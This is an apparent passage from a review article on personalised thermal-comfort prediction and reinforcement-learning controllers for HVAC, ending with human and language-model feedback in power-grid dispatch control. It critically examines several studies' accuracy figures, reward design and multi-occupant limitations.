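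Other answers were less consistent. Participant 4 was satisfied at 22 °C but later asked for a warmer room at 22.5 °C. Participant 6 voted for "warmer" at 23.5 °C while commenting "I like the temperature". These answers needn't be mistakes, because air temperature wasn't the only thing that varied. The researchers fixed the blinds and the lighting, but participants chose their own clothes, took breaks and had experienced different temperatures earlier in the day. They also knew that the temperature would keep changing, and the researchers think some of them wrote favourable comments to keep it where it was. The same motive could have led someone to vote "satisfied" in a room that was only acceptable.

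The study estimated what people preferred but didn't train a controller or include energy costs. In *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls*, Tekler, Lei and colleagues (2023) connected predicted preferences to the controls of a simulated building. Their program also chose the most informative conditions to ask about. The comfort votes came from 58 real people.

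### A predictor that votes on the occupant's behalf

Even a few questions a day can become a nuisance, so Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, trained a model to predict each occupant's answers. They used an existing dataset in which 14 people wore sensors during everyday activities and reported whether they wanted their environment cooler, warmer or unchanged. The sensors measured heart rate, skin temperature at the wrist and ankle, and the temperature close to the body. A weather station recorded outdoor conditions.

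For each person, the researchers trained the predictor on the first 80 per cent of the records, using part of these to choose between models, and tested it on the last 20 per cent. With the most accurate set of inputs, accuracy averaged 71.5 per cent but ranged from 39 to 89 per cent across people.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because most votes were for "no change" and always predicting that would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Fleiss' kappa does but compares only two sets of answers, averaged 0.12 between predictions and votes. For participant 8, the predictor was 89 per cent accurate but had a kappa of zero, the same scores a program would get by giving the same answer every time.

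Ihianle and colleagues then trained controllers against these predictors. At each step, the controller can raise or lower the temperature by up to five degrees or leave it alone. The predictor estimates the chance that the person would now vote for "no change". A higher chance increases the controller's reward, while large adjustments, frequent changes and a stand-in for energy use reduce it. The dataset contains no indoor temperatures, thermostat settings or energy readings, so the adjustments apply to a made-up temperature scale rather than a model of a real building, and nobody experienced their effects.

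The researchers compared three kinds of controller, each with three sets of inputs. A contextual bandit optimizes only for the immediate reward, while Q-learning and a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network, also optimize for later rewards.

| | Bandit | Q-learning | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a "no change" vote | 68–70% | 66–67% | 66–68% |
| Decisions to change nothing | 78–82% | 98% | 33–43% |
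| Decisions that matched the recorded vote | 60–62% | 69% | 38–44% |
| Kappa with the recorded votes | 0.04 to 0.05 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.05 to 0.13 |

Q-learning matched the votes most often because it almost always did nothing and most people wanted no change. Its kappa was slightly below zero, so it was no better than chance at recognising when someone was too warm or too cold. The deep Q-network was somewhat better at this but made many unnecessary changes. Predicted comfort favoured the bandit, although the deep Q-network agreed better with the votes after correcting for chance. (The votes are an imperfect standard here, because they describe the conditions people actually experienced and not the ones the controller would have created.)

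A wrong prediction produces a wrong reward. Suppose someone is cold, but the predictor puts the chance of a "no change" vote at 90 per cent. The controller then gets a high reward for leaving the room as it is, and nothing in the training corrects the error, because the same predictor is also used to evaluate the result. For someone like participant 8, the controller could get a nearly perfect comfort score without ever responding to a request for warmth. The paper doesn't report whether controllers did worse for people whose votes were harder to predict, which would have measured the effect of such errors.

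The energy results are also hard to interpret. The paper gives the average size of Q-learning's adjustments as about 2.6 degrees. But Q-learning changes nothing 98 per cent of the time and never adjusts by more than five degrees, so the average can't be more than about 0.1. The claim that Q-learning provides the most comfort per unit of adjustment depends on the 2.6-degree figure.

### One thermostat, several people

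A personal predictor is of limited use in a room where people want different temperatures. Participants 1 and 2 in the Indiana study had separate offices, and their estimated best temperatures were 24.0 and 22.5 °C. If they shared an office, a controller might compromise on 23.25 °C, but that would probably satisfy neither, because participant 1 wanted a warmer room even at 23.5 °C and participant 2 wanted a cooler one at 23 °C. Such differences are common. In field studies that Awalgaonkar's team cites, comfort ratings had a standard deviation of about one point on a seven-point scale, which corresponds to about 3 °C.

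If two occupants who preferred different temperatures shared a thermostat, their overrides would look like those of one person who kept changing their mind. Averaging the overrides would hide the disagreement. The controller would need a record of who made each change, which an ordinary thermostat doesn't keep. Kane and Sharma mostly avoided the problem by studying people who lived alone. In the simulated household, the occupancy data came from a home with several residents, but the formula set everyone's preferred temperature to 22 °C.

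People who share a home also don't respond independently. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies, describes comfort at home as partly a matter of social norms, empathy and negotiation. Someone may leave the heating low because a partner feels warm or because money is short. A controller that treats the lack of an override as comfort would then learn to keep the room too cold for that person. Separate votes would show when occupants disagree. Kane and Sharma mention a commercial system, Comfy, that uses occupants' votes to set the temperature in shared offices, but someone still has to decide how to combine the votes.

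### Operators of power grids

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have trained a grid or storage controller on operators' comparisons. In the battery experiment, a program produced the labels. In *Improving the Precision of Hidden Danger Recognition in Power Dispatch Duty Logs*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) used experts' scores at a Chinese grid company, but the program they trained finds hazards in written logs and doesn't control the grid.

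*LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration* (Tu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of control. Its controller sets the output and voltage of generators in a simulated grid every hour. The ordinary reward covers generating costs and violations of physical limits, such as overloaded lines. At regular intervals, a language model also scores the controller's decisions against operating rules written in plain language. If a score looks suspicious, such as a high score despite a serious violation, a human expert can correct it or change the scoring instructions. The program adds the resulting score to the reward.

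| Training reward | Limits violated, small grid | Cost, small grid | Limits violated, large grid | Cost, large grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 7.41% | 577 | 9.61% | 212,000 |
| With the language model's scores | 4.26% | 555 | 9.33% | 142,000 |
| With the expert's corrections | 2.53% | 613 | 8.29% | 178,000 |

Compared with using the language model's scores alone, the expert's corrections reduced violations on both grids but raised costs by about 10 per cent on the small grid and 25 per cent on the large one. An operator might accept the higher costs for a safer grid, but Tu and colleagues didn't ask operators about this trade-off. The results come from a single random start and ten test days, and on the large grid the expert's effect was smaller than the standard deviation of either result. Tu and colleagues don't say who the expert was, how many scores the expert corrected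 or whether a second expert would have made the same corrections.
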